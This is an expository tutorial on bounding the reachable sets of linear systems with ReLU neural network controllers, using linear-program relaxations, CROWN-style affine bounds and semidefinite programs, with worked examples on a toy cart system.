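# Bounding where a linear system with a neural network controller can go, using linear programming

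## The problem: which states can the system reach?

Reachability analysis determines which states a system can reach over time from a given set of starting states. Engineers use it to prove safety. If the set of states that an aircraft can reach contains no collision, the aircraft cannot collide as long as the model's assumptions hold. Control theorists have worked on the subject for decades, mostly for systems controlled by hand-written formulas. The problem became harder when engineers began using neural networks as controllers. An early example is a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, which *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) used as its test case. The system's 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU neurons, read the speeds and courses of two aircraft and advise whether to turn.

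Simulating many runs is the usual way to check such a controller. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) note in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* that industry relies on simulation because it scales, but that it cannot give a formal guarantee. Each simulation covers only one of infinitely many starting states. A proof has to cover all of them at once, so it must compute with sets of states. The simplest case where this is difficult is a linear system controlled by a ReLU network.

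### Plant, controller, closed loop

The *plant* is the physical system under control: a cart, a drone, an aircraft. Its *state* x is a list of numbers describing its condition, such as position and velocity. Time runs in steps. At each step the *controller* takes in the state and outputs a control input u, for instance a thrust, and the plant moves to its next state. For a linear plant the rule is

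x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + c,

where the matrix A gives the motion without control, B gives the effect of the control, and c is a known constant push such as gravity. If the controller is a neural network π, then u(t) = π(x(t)), and the rule becomes

x(t+1) = f(x(t)) = A x(t) + B π(x(t)) + c.

This combination of plant and controller is called the *closed loop* because the network's output changes the state, and the changed state is the network's next input. Papers also call it a neural feedback loop, a neural feedback system or a neural-network control system. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi and colleagues, 2021) also includes sensor noise, random disturbances and matrices that may change with time, but the problem can be understood without them.

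The network itself is a chain of layers. It starts from z₀ = x, computes

zₖ = ReLU(Wₖ zₖ₋₁ + bₖ) for k = 1, …, m−1,

and outputs π(x) = Wₘ zₘ₋₁ + bₘ. Training fixes the weight matrices Wₖ and the bias vectors bₖ. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is the function max(0, z), acting on each entry separately. Everything else in the closed loop is linear, so all the difficulty comes from these maxima.

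A toy system with two state variables and one neuron is small enough to work out by hand. Let x₁ be the position of a cart on a rail, x₂ its velocity and u its acceleration over one unit of time:

x₁(t+1) = x₁ + x₂ + 0.5u,  x₂(t+1) = x₂ + u.

In matrix form, A = [1 1; 0 1], B = [0.5; 1] and c = 0. Control engineers call this plant the double integrator. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino et al., 2026) lists it, along with quadrotors and simplified cars, among the small simulated systems on which set-based methods have had most of their successes. The controller is u = −ReLU(x₁ + x₂). The sum x₁ + x₂ is where the cart would be after one step with no control, so the controller pushes left when that position is positive and otherwise does nothing. It is a poor controller because it does nothing to stop a cart drifting off to the left.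 The cart may start anywhere in the square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1].

### The reachable set, and the toy system's first step

Write X₀ for the set of possible starting states. The *reachable set* after t steps, Rₜ, follows from a recursion:

R₀ = X₀,  Rₜ₊₁ = f(Rₜ),

where f(Rₜ) means the set of all f(x) with x in Rₜ. So Rₜ contains every state that the closed loop can be in at time t, and no others.

For the toy system, we can find R₁ by treating the neuron's two cases separately. Where x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, the neuron outputs 0 and the new state is (x₁ + x₂, x₂). These starting states form a triangle with corners (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A linear map sends a triangle to a triangle, so we only need to map the corners, which land on (−2, −1), (0, −1) and (0, 1). The image has area 2.

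Where x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0, the neuron outputs x₁ + x₂, so the new state is ((x₁ + x₂)/2, −x₁). The corners (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (1, 1) go to (0, −1), (0, 1) and (1, −1), which are the corners of a triangle of area 1.

The two images share the vertical edge from (0, −1) to (0, 1). Together they form the exact one-step set, a larger triangle with corners (−2, −1), (1, −1) and (0, 1) and area 3. A *box* is a set given by one interval for each state variable. The smallest box around this triangle is [−2, 1] × [−1, 1], which has area 6, twice the triangle's area.

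The two halves happen to form a convex shape, but in general the pieces need not. Manganaris and colleagues say early methods gave such large errors partly because boxes are a poor fit for the output sets of networks, which are often non-convex.

### What a set that is too large can still prove

The reachable set is usually computed to answer a *reach-avoid* question, namely whether the system ends up in a goal set G and stays out of an unsafe set Uₜ at each time t. Everett and colleagues count the system as verified over a horizon of N steps if R_N lies inside G and Rₜ does not intersect Uₜ for any t from 0 to N. Akinwande and colleagues require only that each trajectory be in the goal set at some step, which may differ between starting states.

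Both tests can use an *over-approximation* R̄ₜ in place of each exact set Rₜ, where R̄ₜ contains Rₜ and may contain other states. If R̄_N lies inside G, so does R_N. If R̄ₜ does not touch the unsafe set, neither does Rₜ. A method is *sound* if its output always contains the true reachable set. Soundness carries over from one step to the next, because if R̄ₜ contains Rₜ and R̄ₜ₊₁ contains f(R̄ₜ), then R̄ₜ₊₁ also contains f(Rₜ), which is Rₜ₊₁.

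The price is that a sound method can fail to prove something true. Take the toy system after one step, with the box as over-approximation:

- Let the unsafe states be those with x₁ ≥ 1.5. The box stops at x₁ = 1, so the system is safe, and the proof is complete.
- Let the unsafe states be those with x₁ ≥ 0.5 and x₂ ≥ 0.5. The system is again safe, since every point of the exact triangle satisfies 2x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 and every unsafe state has 2x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.5. But the box contains the point (0.5, 0.5), so the box cannot show it.
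- Let the unsafe states be a small disc around the origin. A cart that starts at the origin stays there, so the danger is real. Every sound over-approximation contains the origin, and none of them can certify the system as safe.

A positive answer is therefore reliable, but a negative one may mean either that the system is unsafe or that the set is too big. Proving the system unsafe requires an actual trajectory into the unsafe set, which simulation can find.

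An over-approximation is *conservative*, or *loose*, if it is much larger than the true set, and *tight* if it is close to the true set. Soundness alone is of little use, since the whole plane is a sound answer to every reachability question. In a closed loop, the network's outputs influence its next inputs, so conservatism about the outputs compounds over time, as Everett (2021) points out in the tutorial *Neural Network Verification in Control*.

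### Why not compute the exact set?

The hand calculation above worked because one neuron has only two cases. A network with n neurons has up to 2ⁿ combinations of neurons switched on and off. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) calls each combination an activation pattern and describes how the network behaves within it. Once the pattern is fixed, each ReLU either passes its input through or outputs zero, so the network reduces to a single affine function, a matrix times x plus a constant. The inputs that produce the pattern are those that satisfy one linear inequality per neuron.

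A *polytope* is a bounded set defined by finitely many linear inequalities, such as a triangle or a box. If the initial set is a polytope, its overlap with each region is either empty or a polytope, and the closed loop maps each nonempty overlap affinely to another polytope. The exact reachable set is therefore a finite union of polytopes, but the number of polytopes can be too large to handle.

Not every pattern occurs, and when the state has few dimensions, most do not. For a network with d inputs and L hidden layers of at most n neurons each, the number of regions is at most of order n^(Ld), according to Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*. Doubling either the number of layers or the number of state variables squares this bound. *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models* (2026) gives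 a lower bound due to Guido Montúfar, which shows that some networks of this shape have at least on the order of (n/d)^((L−1)d) · n^d regions, the same power of n as in the upper bound. Stargalla and colleagues prove that counting a network's regions exactly is intractable under standard assumptions, even with one hidden layer.

The number of pieces can grow with each time step, because each polytope in R₁ is a starting set for the second step and may split again. If one step can split a set into K pieces, t steps can produce Kᵗ. Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems Based on Constrained Zonotopes*, compute exact sets in this way and say the method's main drawback is that, in the worst case, the number of pieces grows exponentially with both layers and neurons.

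Complexity theory gives little hope of an efficient algorithm that answers the safety question without listing the pieces. Katz and colleagues stated in 2017 that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which puts it in a large class of problems with no known efficient general algorithm. Their claim was right, but the proof had gaps, which *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) closed. The original argument for membership in NP was to guess an input and check it, but it didn't show that a suitable input can be written in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which linear piece each neuron is on, then use linear programming to decide the rest. They also repaired the proof of NP-hardness, which encodes a logical formula as a network, and showed that the problem is hard even with one hidden layer and a single output.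 Their proof also shows that the difficulty comes from the number of ReLUs, since the problem can be solved in polynomial time if that number stays below a fixed limit.

All this also applies to closed loops. When A = 0, the next state is B π(x) + c, so one-step reachability includes every question about which outputs a network can produce.

Control systems often have only a few state variables, and an NP-complete problem can still be easy in low dimension. Froese and colleagues show that even then, if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, essentially no method is faster than going through all the regions, which takes time about n^(Ld). This hypothesis is the unproved assumption that deciding whether a logical formula can be satisfied takes exponential time in the worst case.

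If the number of steps is unlimited, no algorithm can decide in general whether the system reaches a given set. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) proves this by constructing networks with three inputs and three outputs that carry out one step of a two-counter machine, a simple kind of computer. The plant returns the network's output as the next state, so the loop reaches a certain set exactly when the machine halts, and whether such a machine halts is undecidable. The reach-avoid test therefore uses a fixed horizon N.

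These are worst-case results, and particular networks can be easier to analyze. Katz and colleagues found that their search could skip many of the ReLUs in the collision-avoidance networks, and exact methods work for small control loops. But according to Everett's tutorial, exact solving is often too slow for networks of reasonable size, and most published methods use over-approximations instead.

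### Linear programs and enclosing polytopes

A *linear program* (LP) is the problem of maximising or minimising a linear function subject to linear inequalities, and algorithms solve it in polynomial time. LPs can be used to over-approximate a set S. For a direction given by a vector a, let h be the largest value of aᵀx over S. Every point of S then satisfies aᵀx ≤ h, so S lies on one side of a flat boundary that just touches it. Repeating this for several directions gives a set of inequalities, and the points that satisfy all of them form a region containing S. If the directions are varied enough to bound this region, it is a polytope, and the chosen vectors are its *facet directions*, each perpendicular to one face. How closely the polytope fits S depends on the directions, as Frehse (2015) stresses for reachability methods of this type.

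Everett and colleagues pose the one-step problem for the closed loop in this form, maximising aᵀx(t+1) over all x(t) in the current set for each direction a. The simplest choice is to use both directions along every coordinate axis, which yields a box. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025), among others, does this. In the toy system, the four maxima along the axes give the box of area 6. The directions (0, −1), (2, 1) and (−1, 1) would instead give the exact triangle. The maximum along each is 1, so the triangle is described by −x₂ ≤ 1, 2x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 and −x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1, but choosing these directions requires already knowing the triangle.

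The maximisation is not yet a linear program, because x(t+1) depends on x(t) through the ReLUs. In the toy system, it splits into two linear programs. To find the right-hand edge of the box, one maximises x₁ + x₂ over the half of the square where x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, which gives 0, then (x₁ + x₂)/2 over the other half, which gives 1, and takes the larger. With n neurons, a single direction can require 2ⁿ linear programs. However, an enclosing set needs only an upper bound on the maximum, which gives a valid but possibly looser inequality. A single linear program can find such a bound if each ReLU is replaced by linear inequalities that it always satisfies.

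## Replacing each ReLU by linear inequalities, 2017–2018

Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, gave three such inequalities. They need one piece of information about each neuron, an interval that contains its input. Let z be the neuron's *pre-activation*, the weighted sum plus bias that enters the ReLU, and let h = max(0, z) be its output. Suppose that l ≤ z ≤ u for every state in the set under study. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is *unstable*, because its input can have either sign. Ehlers replaces the equation h = max(0, z) for such a neuron by

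h ≥ 0,  h ≥ z,  h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

In a plot of h against z, the ReLU is a bent line that runs along the z-axis from (l, 0) to the origin and then rises to (u, u). The first two inequalities keep the point (z, h) on or above the bent line. The third keeps it on or below the straight line joining its ends. The points that satisfy all three form a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), hence the name *triangle relaxation*.

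### The triangle and its size

The true output always satisfies the three inequalities. The first two hold because max(0, z) is at least as large as 0 and z. For the third, if z ≤ 0, then h = 0 and the right-hand side is not negative because z ≥ l. If z ≥ 0, then h = z, and multiplying out z(u − l) ≤ u(z − l) leaves −lz ≤ −lu, which is true because −l is positive and z ≤ u. The triangle therefore contains every pair (z, h) the neuron can produce, so a maximum over the triangle is never below the true maximum. No smaller convex region contains the ReLU graph, because the triangle's three corners lie on the graph and any convex set containing them contains the whole triangle.

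The triangle also contains points that the neuron cannot produce. For a given z, the highest permitted output exceeds the true one by u(z − l)/(u − l) if z ≤ 0, and by −l(u − z)/(u − l) if z ≥ 0. The first expression grows with z and the second shrinks, so the gap is largest at z = 0, where it equals −lu/(u − l). The triangle has base −l and height u, so its area is −lu/2.

In the toy system, z = x₁ + x₂ lies in [−2, 2] over the starting square. The third inequality becomes h ≤ z/2 + 1, the largest gap is 1, and the area is 2. When x₁ + x₂ = 0, the real controller applies no push, but the relaxation allows a leftward push of any strength up to 1.

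The position of the interval matters as much as its width. The interval [−0.1, 3.9] is as wide as [−2, 2], but its largest gap is just under 0.1 because the neuron is on over almost all of it. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is always on and h = z, and if u ≤ 0, it is always off and h = 0. In both cases the neuron is *stable* and adds no error, because a linear equation describes it exactly.

Many neurons can be stable when the input set is small. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, counted stable and possibly unstable neurons in networks that recognise handwritten digits, letting each pixel change by at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one network with 48,064 ReLUs, an average of only about 312 were possibly unstable. Larger input sets make more neurons unstable. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial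 Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, plotted the true output sets of small random networks next to the relaxed ones. The two nearly coincided when each input could vary by 0.05, but the relaxation was much looser at 0.25.

### The exact encoding with a binary variable

Dropping one requirement from an exact description of the neuron also gives the triangle. A *mixed-integer linear program* is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Lomuscio and Maganti (2017), in *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, were early to encode ReLU networks in this way. The version that Tjeng and colleagues use gives each unstable neuron a binary variable δ, equal to 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off:

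h ≥ 0,  h ≥ z,  h ≤ uδ,  h ≤ z − l(1 − δ),  δ ∈ {0, 1}.

Setting δ = 0 forces h = 0, and h ≥ z then requires z ≤ 0. Setting δ = 1 turns the fourth inequality into h ≤ z, which together with h ≥ z gives h = z. The encoding is exact, but a solver may have to try both values of δ for every neuron, so it may again face 2ⁿ combinations.

Now let δ be any number between 0 and 1. The third and fourth inequalities rearrange to δ ≥ h/u and δ ≤ (z − l − h)/(−l). A suitable δ exists only if the first bound is no larger than the second, which rearranges to h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), the upper side of the triangle. Relaxing δ in this way turns the mixed-integer program into an ordinary linear program, which Tjeng and colleagues note is Ehlers's formulation.

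Tight bounds l and u speed up even an exact solver. When Tjeng and colleagues replaced them with −M and M, where M is the larger of −l and u, the mean solving time per image for one digit classifier rose from 3.5 seconds to 4,598 seconds.

### One linear program for the whole network

Wong and Kolter wrote the relaxation of an entire network as one linear program. To state it, let zₖ now be the vector of pre-activations in layer k and hₖ the vector of outputs, which the earlier layer formula called zₖ. For a set X of inputs and a direction c, the program is to maximise cᵀ(Wₘhₘ₋₁ + bₘ) subject to

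- h₀ = x, with x in X;
- zₖ = Wₖhₖ₋₁ + bₖ for each hidden layer k;
- the three triangle inequalities for each unstable neuron;
- h = z or h = 0 for each stable neuron.

If X is a polytope, every constraint is linear. The program has a few variables and inequalities per neuron, so its size grows in proportion to the number of neurons and connections.

Ehlers had used the relaxation as an aid in a search over which neurons are on and off. Wong and Kolter dropped the search and took the relaxed bound as the answer. They wanted to train image classifiers that provably cannot be fooled by small changes to the image. For one digit classifier trained this way, their method guaranteed an error rate of at most 5.82% under any change of up to 0.1 per pixel. Tjeng and colleagues calculated that the exact rate was 4.38%.

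That was a favourable case, because training had pushed the network towards tight bounds. For a digit classifier with ordinary training, Wong and Kolter's upper bound on the error rate under attack was 100%, which guarantees nothing, although the strongest attack they tried fooled the classifier on only 82% of images. A neural network controller with ordinary training may be closer to this case.

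Each triangle also describes its neuron separately from the others. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) found in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that this limits this whole family of methods.

### Where the intervals come from

Writing the linear program requires l and u for every neuron. They are easy to find in the first hidden layer if the inputs lie in a box. A weighted sum is largest when each input with a positive weight is at the upper end of its interval and each input with a negative weight is at the lower end. It is smallest when these are reversed. This method, called *interval arithmetic*, gives exact bounds for the first layer.

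In later layers interval arithmetic loses information, because it treats the outputs of the previous layer as if they could vary independently. A small extension of the toy controller shows the effect. Keep z = x₁ + x₂, add a second neuron with output ReLU(z + 1), and pass the difference

d = ReLU(z) − ReLU(z + 1)

to a neuron in a second layer. The true range of d is [−1, 0], so the second-layer neuron is always off. Interval arithmetic knows only that the first output lies in [0, 2] and the second in [0, 3]. It gives d the range [−3, 2], and the second-layer neuron appears to be unstable.

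The triangles give a much narrower range than [−3, 2] because both outputs still depend on the same z. The first output is at most z/2 + 1, and the second is at least max(0, z + 1). The difference between these bounds is greatest at z = −1, where it is 0.5. A similar calculation gives a minimum of −1.5. The resulting range, [−1.5, 0.5], still contains positive numbers, so the second-layer neuron gets a triangle it does not need. The largest gap of that triangle is 1.2 with the interval-arithmetic range and 0.375 with the range from the linear program.

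Errors build up through the layers. A loose range for one neuron makes its triangle larger, which loosens the ranges in the next layer and makes some stable neurons appear unstable. Wong and Kolter give an example of a network with four hidden layers of 100 neurons each and random weights. One output had a true range of [1.81, 1.85], and their relaxation came close to it. Simple layer-by-layer intervals gave [−11.68, 13.47].

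Ehlers uses interval arithmetic to find an initial range for each neuron, builds the linear program from these ranges, and then solves it twice per neuron to find the neuron's maximum and minimum values. The new ranges give a tighter program, and the process can repeat. Each round requires two linear programs per neuron, which is a lot of computation for a network with thousands of neurons.

### One line above, one line below

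Wong and Kolter used *duality* to avoid the solver. Every linear program has a dual, a second linear program in which any feasible point gives a valid bound on the original optimum, though not necessarily the tightest one. They showed that a single backward pass through a slightly modified network produces such a point. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) introduced Fast-Lin, which also computes bounds layer by layer without a solver. It was at least 100 times faster than methods based on linear programs, with bounds of similar quality.

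Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, generalised Fast-Lin in a method named CROWN. It keeps the upper side of the triangle but replaces the two lower sides by a single line through the origin:

αz ≤ h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with 0 ≤ α ≤ 1.

The lower line is sound for every α in this range, because αz ≤ z when z ≥ 0 and αz ≤ 0 when z ≤ 0. The region between the two lines is larger than the triangle. For the toy neuron with α = 0 or α = 1, its area is 4 instead of 2. But each ReLU now has one linear function above it and one below it, and linear functions are easy to substitute into each other.

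The substitution runs backwards from the output. Suppose the quantity of interest is at most λᵀhₖ + γ, a weighted sum of the outputs of layer k plus a constant. At the start, λ is a row of the last weight matrix and γ is the matching bias. One step of the procedure is as follows:

1. For each neuron j with λⱼ ≥ 0, replace hⱼ by its upper line. A larger hⱼ makes the sum larger, so this keeps the upper bound valid.
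2. For each neuron j with λⱼ < 0, replace hⱼ by its lower line, for the same reason with the sign reversed.
3. The result is a linear function of the pre-activations zₖ. Substitute zₖ = Wₖhₖ₋₁ + bₖ and collect terms, which gives a new λ and γ for layer k − 1.

After the first layer, only h₀ = x remains. Swapping the two lines gives a lower bound. The outcome is a pair of *affine bounds* on the whole network,

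Φx + φ ≤ π(x) ≤ Ψx + ψ for every x in X,

where Φ and Ψ are matrices and φ and ψ are constant vectors. For the toy controller, π(x) = −h, so the signs reverse and the bounds are

−(x₁ + x₂)/2 − 1 ≤ π(x) ≤ −α(x₁ + x₂).

If X is a box, the signs of the coefficients determine the extreme values of these functions, as in the first layer, so no solver is needed. CROWN obtains the pre-activation ranges in the same way, by treating each hidden layer in turn as the output. For m layers of n neurons, the whole computation takes on the order of m²n³ operations. Zhang and colleagues bounded networks with over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

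The affine bounds are more useful than a pair of numbers because they keep the dependence on x. When two neurons depend on the same input, their contributions can cancel during the substitution. Interval arithmetic discards this dependence at every layer.

### Choosing the lower slope

Any α between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound, but some values give better bounds than others. Zhang and colleagues choose the slope that minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU. This area is αl²/2 to the left of zero and (1 − α)u²/2 to the right. The total is linear in α, so the minimum lies at one end: α = 1 if u ≥ |l|, and α = 0 otherwise. Fast-Lin instead makes the lower line parallel to the upper one by setting α = u/(u − l), the value Wong and Kolter also fixed in their dual. In tests on image classifiers, Zhang and colleagues' adaptive rule certified up to 26% larger input changes than Fast-Lin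 and took less than about twice as long.

The rule sets the slope α from l and u alone, although the best slope depends on the direction in which one wants to bound the system. For the toy neuron, u = |l| = 2, and the rule breaks this tie by setting α = 1. The upper bound on the control is then −(x₁ + x₂), which reaches 2 at the corner (−1, −1), although the controller never outputs a positive number. Setting α = 0 would give an upper bound of 0, which is exact. But for the sum of x₁, x₂ and the control, whose true maximum is 0, α = 1 gives the exact bound and α = 0 gives 2.

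The extended example shows how much the lower line's slope α matters in deeper networks. Substituting the upper line for ReLU(z) and the lower line for ReLU(z + 1) gives the upper bound d ≤ z/2 + 1 − α(z + 1). CROWN's rule sets α = 1, so the bound becomes −z/2, which is at most 1. With α = 1/2, the z terms cancel and the bound is 0.5, the same as the linear program's. For the lower bound on d, the best slope for ReLU(z) is 3/4, which again gives the linear program's bound.

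| Method | Range of d | Largest gap at the next ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | [−3, 2] | 1.2 |
| CROWN's rule for α | [−2, 1] | 0.67 |
| Fast-Lin's parallel lines | [−2, 0.75] | 0.55 |
| Best α for each bound | [−1.5, 0.5] | 0.375 |
| Linear program with triangles | [−1.5, 0.5] | 0.375 |
| Exact | [−1, 0] | 0 |

Fast-Lin happens to do slightly better than CROWN's rule here, in spite of the average results on image classifiers. Both are rules of thumb.

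### What later tools changed

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Fast and Complete* that the slopes α correspond to variables of the dual linear program, so the best slopes give the same bound as the linear program if l and u stay fixed. Their method, which others now call α-CROWN, chooses initial slopes by a simple rule and improves them by gradient descent, keeping each one between 0 and 1. Every intermediate bound is sound, so the search can stop at any time. On graphics processors, the method was ten to a hundred times faster than solving the linear program.

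α-CROWN can also give a tighter bound than the linear program. Slopes in early layers affect the ranges l and u of later neurons, and α-CROWN can adjust both together. A linear program has to hold l and u fixed, because treating them as variables would make the problem nonlinear. In an example from *Fast and Complete*, the linear program's bound was much tighter than CROWN's with default slopes, but optimising the slopes soon produced a tighter bound than the linear program's. Rebuilding the linear program with the improved ranges then tightened the bound slightly further.

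The method also became easier to use. Early implementations worked only for particular network designs, and each new design needed its own derivation. In *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020) released auto_LiRPA, a library that derives the affine bounds automatically. It applies the backward substitution to any calculation made of supported operations, much as standard software computes gradients.

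The verifier α,β-CROWN still builds on CROWN, auto_LiRPA and optimised slopes, and adds a search that splits the problem into cases, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026). *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) applies the same bounds to a closed loop by treating the plant and controller as one calculation.

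## The first closed-loop bounds: separate intervals and semidefinite programs, 2018–2020

The simplest way to extend a bound on a network to the closed loop is to treat the controller and the plant separately. This scheme first bounds the controller's output over the current set of states, then lets the plant receive any control within those bounds, whatever state it is in. Xiang and Johnson (2018) built their method on this scheme in *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems*.

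### Separate intervals

Suppose R̄ₜ contains every state the system can be in at time t, and the box Uₜ contains π(x) for every x in R̄ₜ. The next set is

R̄ₜ₊₁ = {Ax + Bu + c : x in R̄ₜ, u in Uₜ},

or a box around it. This is sound because the control that the network really outputs at x is one of the controls in Uₜ, so the true next state is in the set.

In the toy system, x₁ + x₂ lies between −2 and 2 over the starting square, so u lies in [−2, 0]. The interval bounds are then [−3, 2] for the new position x₁ + x₂ + 0.5u and [−3, 1] for the new velocity x₂ + u. These intervals form a box of area 20, while the exact set has area 3 and the smallest box around it has area 6.

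The range [−2, 0] is exact, so a better bound on the network would not help. The excess comes from pairing states with controls that the controller would not produce in those states. To reach the velocity −3, a cart already moving left at speed 1 would need the hardest push to the left. But when x₂ = −1, x₁ + x₂ is never positive, so the controller does nothing. It pushes with full strength only at the corner (1, 1). Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops*, say that this approach in effect treats the controller as an adversary. It takes little computation and works for almost any network and plant, but it cannot account for the controller's helpful reactions to the state.

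The error compounds. Starting the second step from the box of area 20 gives [−7.5, 3] × [−6, 1], with area 73.5, while the exact set shrinks to an area of about 2.6.

Xiang and Johnson refine the scheme by dividing the network's input set into cells and bounding the output over each cell with interval arithmetic, which works for any activation function that never decreases. For a linear plant, they also add the sets of states and controls as polytopes instead of putting a box around the result. In one example, with two state variables and a network of five hidden neurons, they prove that the system avoids an unsafe square for ten steps. Dividing each network input into 20 segments gives tighter sets than dividing it into 5.

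In the toy system, adding the sets as polytopes gives a hexagon of area 10. Smaller cells cannot shrink this hexagon because they only tighten the range of controls, which the algorithm then combines with the whole set of states. *Reachable Set Estimation for Neural Network Control Systems* (2020) kept the same two stages and used a simulation-guided method to estimate the range of the network's output.

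Dutta, Chen and Sankaranarayanan (2019), in *Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems using Regressive Polynomial Rule Inference*, tested the two-stage scheme with stronger tools. They combined Sherlock, which computes tight output ranges for ReLU networks, with Flow\*, which computes reachable sets for differential equations. One test used Tora, a benchmark with a motor-driven rotating mass and four state variables, controlled by a network of 300 neurons. Although the starting intervals were only 0.01 wide, after two control steps the error was too large to continue. The combination also failed on all ten systems in their main comparison.

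Their own method approximates the network by a polynomial in the state, plus an interval for the error. Most of the control therefore remains a function of the state, and the method completed 20 control steps on Tora. These plants were nonlinear, which often makes errors grow faster. Dutta and colleagues attribute the error growth to the *wrapping effect*, which comes from enclosing each step's set in a simple shape before computing the next. In the toy system, though, much of the loss occurs within the first step, before any enclosure from an earlier step could contribute to it.

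### Unions of polytopes

In *Reachable Set Estimation and Safety Verification for Piecewise Linear Systems*, Xiang, Tran and colleagues (2018) replaced the intervals with polytopes. The plants they consider switch between several linear rules, each with its own A and B. At each layer, the method goes through the combinations of active and inactive neurons and passes the resulting union of polytopes to the next.

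Xiang and colleagues call the resulting reachable sets exact. This is true only if the computation keeps each control together with the states that produce it. Dutta and colleagues describe the method as abstracting the network's outputs. If the method simply added the set of controls to the set of states, it would again give the hexagon of area 10 for the toy system, even though both sets are exact.

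To keep the number of polytopes from growing over time, Xiang and colleagues replace the union at each step with a single polytope, its *convex hull*, which is the smallest convex set that contains the union. The hull also includes states between the original polytopes that the system may never reach.

Their example shows the effect of the accumulated error. The plant alternates between two random linear rules and is controlled by a random network with four hidden neurons. It starts in the square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1], and the unsafe states form the square [3, 5] × [3, 5]. The method proved safety for steps 0 to 5. Over steps 0 to 10, the computed set overlapped the unsafe square, so the method answered "uncertain", although none of 400 simulated trajectories entered that square. Exact methods came back into use from 2022 with constrained and hybrid zonotopes, which store such sets more compactly.

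### ReLUs as quadratic constraints

In *Reach-SDP*, Hu, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020) kept the link between state and control by putting the plant and the network into one optimisation problem. They describe their method as the first based on convex optimisation for reachability in such closed loops. It builds on DeepSDP, a method for networks alone that Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019) introduced in *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints*.

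Both methods describe a ReLU with input z and output h by three conditions:

h ≥ 0,  h ≥ z,  h² = zh.

The last condition, h(h − z) = 0, means that h is either 0 or z. Together, the three conditions are exact, but the set they describe is not convex, which makes the problem hard.

A further constraint links pairs of neurons. The slope of a ReLU is never below 0 or above 1, so any two neurons i and j satisfy

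(hⱼ − hᵢ)² ≤ (hⱼ − hᵢ)(zⱼ − zᵢ).

Triangles cannot express this constraint because they describe each neuron separately. In the earlier example, the two neurons output ReLU(z) and ReLU(z + 1). Their inputs differ by 1, so the constraint becomes w² ≤ w, where w is the second output minus the first. This means w lies between 0 and 1, so the difference d = ReLU(z) − ReLU(z + 1) = −w lies in [−1, 0], which is its exact range. The linear program with triangles gave [−1.5, 0.5].

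To get a bound from such constraints, Fazlyab and colleagues use the *S-procedure*, a standard technique in control theory. It multiplies each constraint by a number and adds up the results, so that the sum proves the desired inequality. The toy system's velocity after one step, x₂ − h, gives a small example. With μ = 1/(2√2), expanding the right-hand side confirms that

x₂ − h + √2 = μ(1 − x₁²) + μ(1 − x₂²) + 2μ(h(x₁ + x₂) − h²) + μ(x₁ − h)² + μ(x₂ − h + √2)².

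The first two terms on the right are not negative because the cart starts in the square. The ReLU equation makes the third zero, and the last two are squares. The left-hand side is therefore never negative, so the new velocity is at least −√2, or about −1.41. The true minimum is −1. Separate intervals gave a lower bound of −3, and the triangle inequalities give −2 because they permit h = 1 at the corner (1, −1).

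### One semidefinite program for plant and controller

A computer can search for the multipliers. A symmetric matrix M is *positive semidefinite* if vᵀMv ≥ 0 for every vector v, which means that vᵀMv can be written as a sum of squares. A *semidefinite program* (SDP) minimises or maximises a linear function of some variables, subject to the constraint that a matrix depending linearly on them is positive semidefinite. A linear program is the special case in which the matrix is diagonal.

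For the closed loop, Hu and colleagues collect the state x, the outputs of all layers, the control u and the constant 1 into one long vector v. They then write three quadratic expressions in v:

- vᵀM_in v is at least 0 whenever x is in the current set.
- vᵀM_mid v is at least 0 whenever the entries of v obey the network's equations.
- vᵀM_out v is at most 0 exactly when the next state satisfies a chosen inequality.

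M_out encodes the plant's dynamics, because the next state Ax + Bu + c is a linear function of entries of v. For the inequality aᵀx(t+1) ≤ b, the third expression is 2(aᵀ(Ax + Bu + c) − b). The multipliers are variables inside M_in and M_mid.

The program requires that vᵀ(M_in + M_mid + M_out)v ≤ 0 for every v. For an actual state and its actual control, the M_in and M_mid terms are not negative, so the M_out term cannot be positive, and the next state satisfies the bounding inequality. The bound is therefore sound, but it can be loose, because the bounding inequality may hold even when no suitable multipliers exist.

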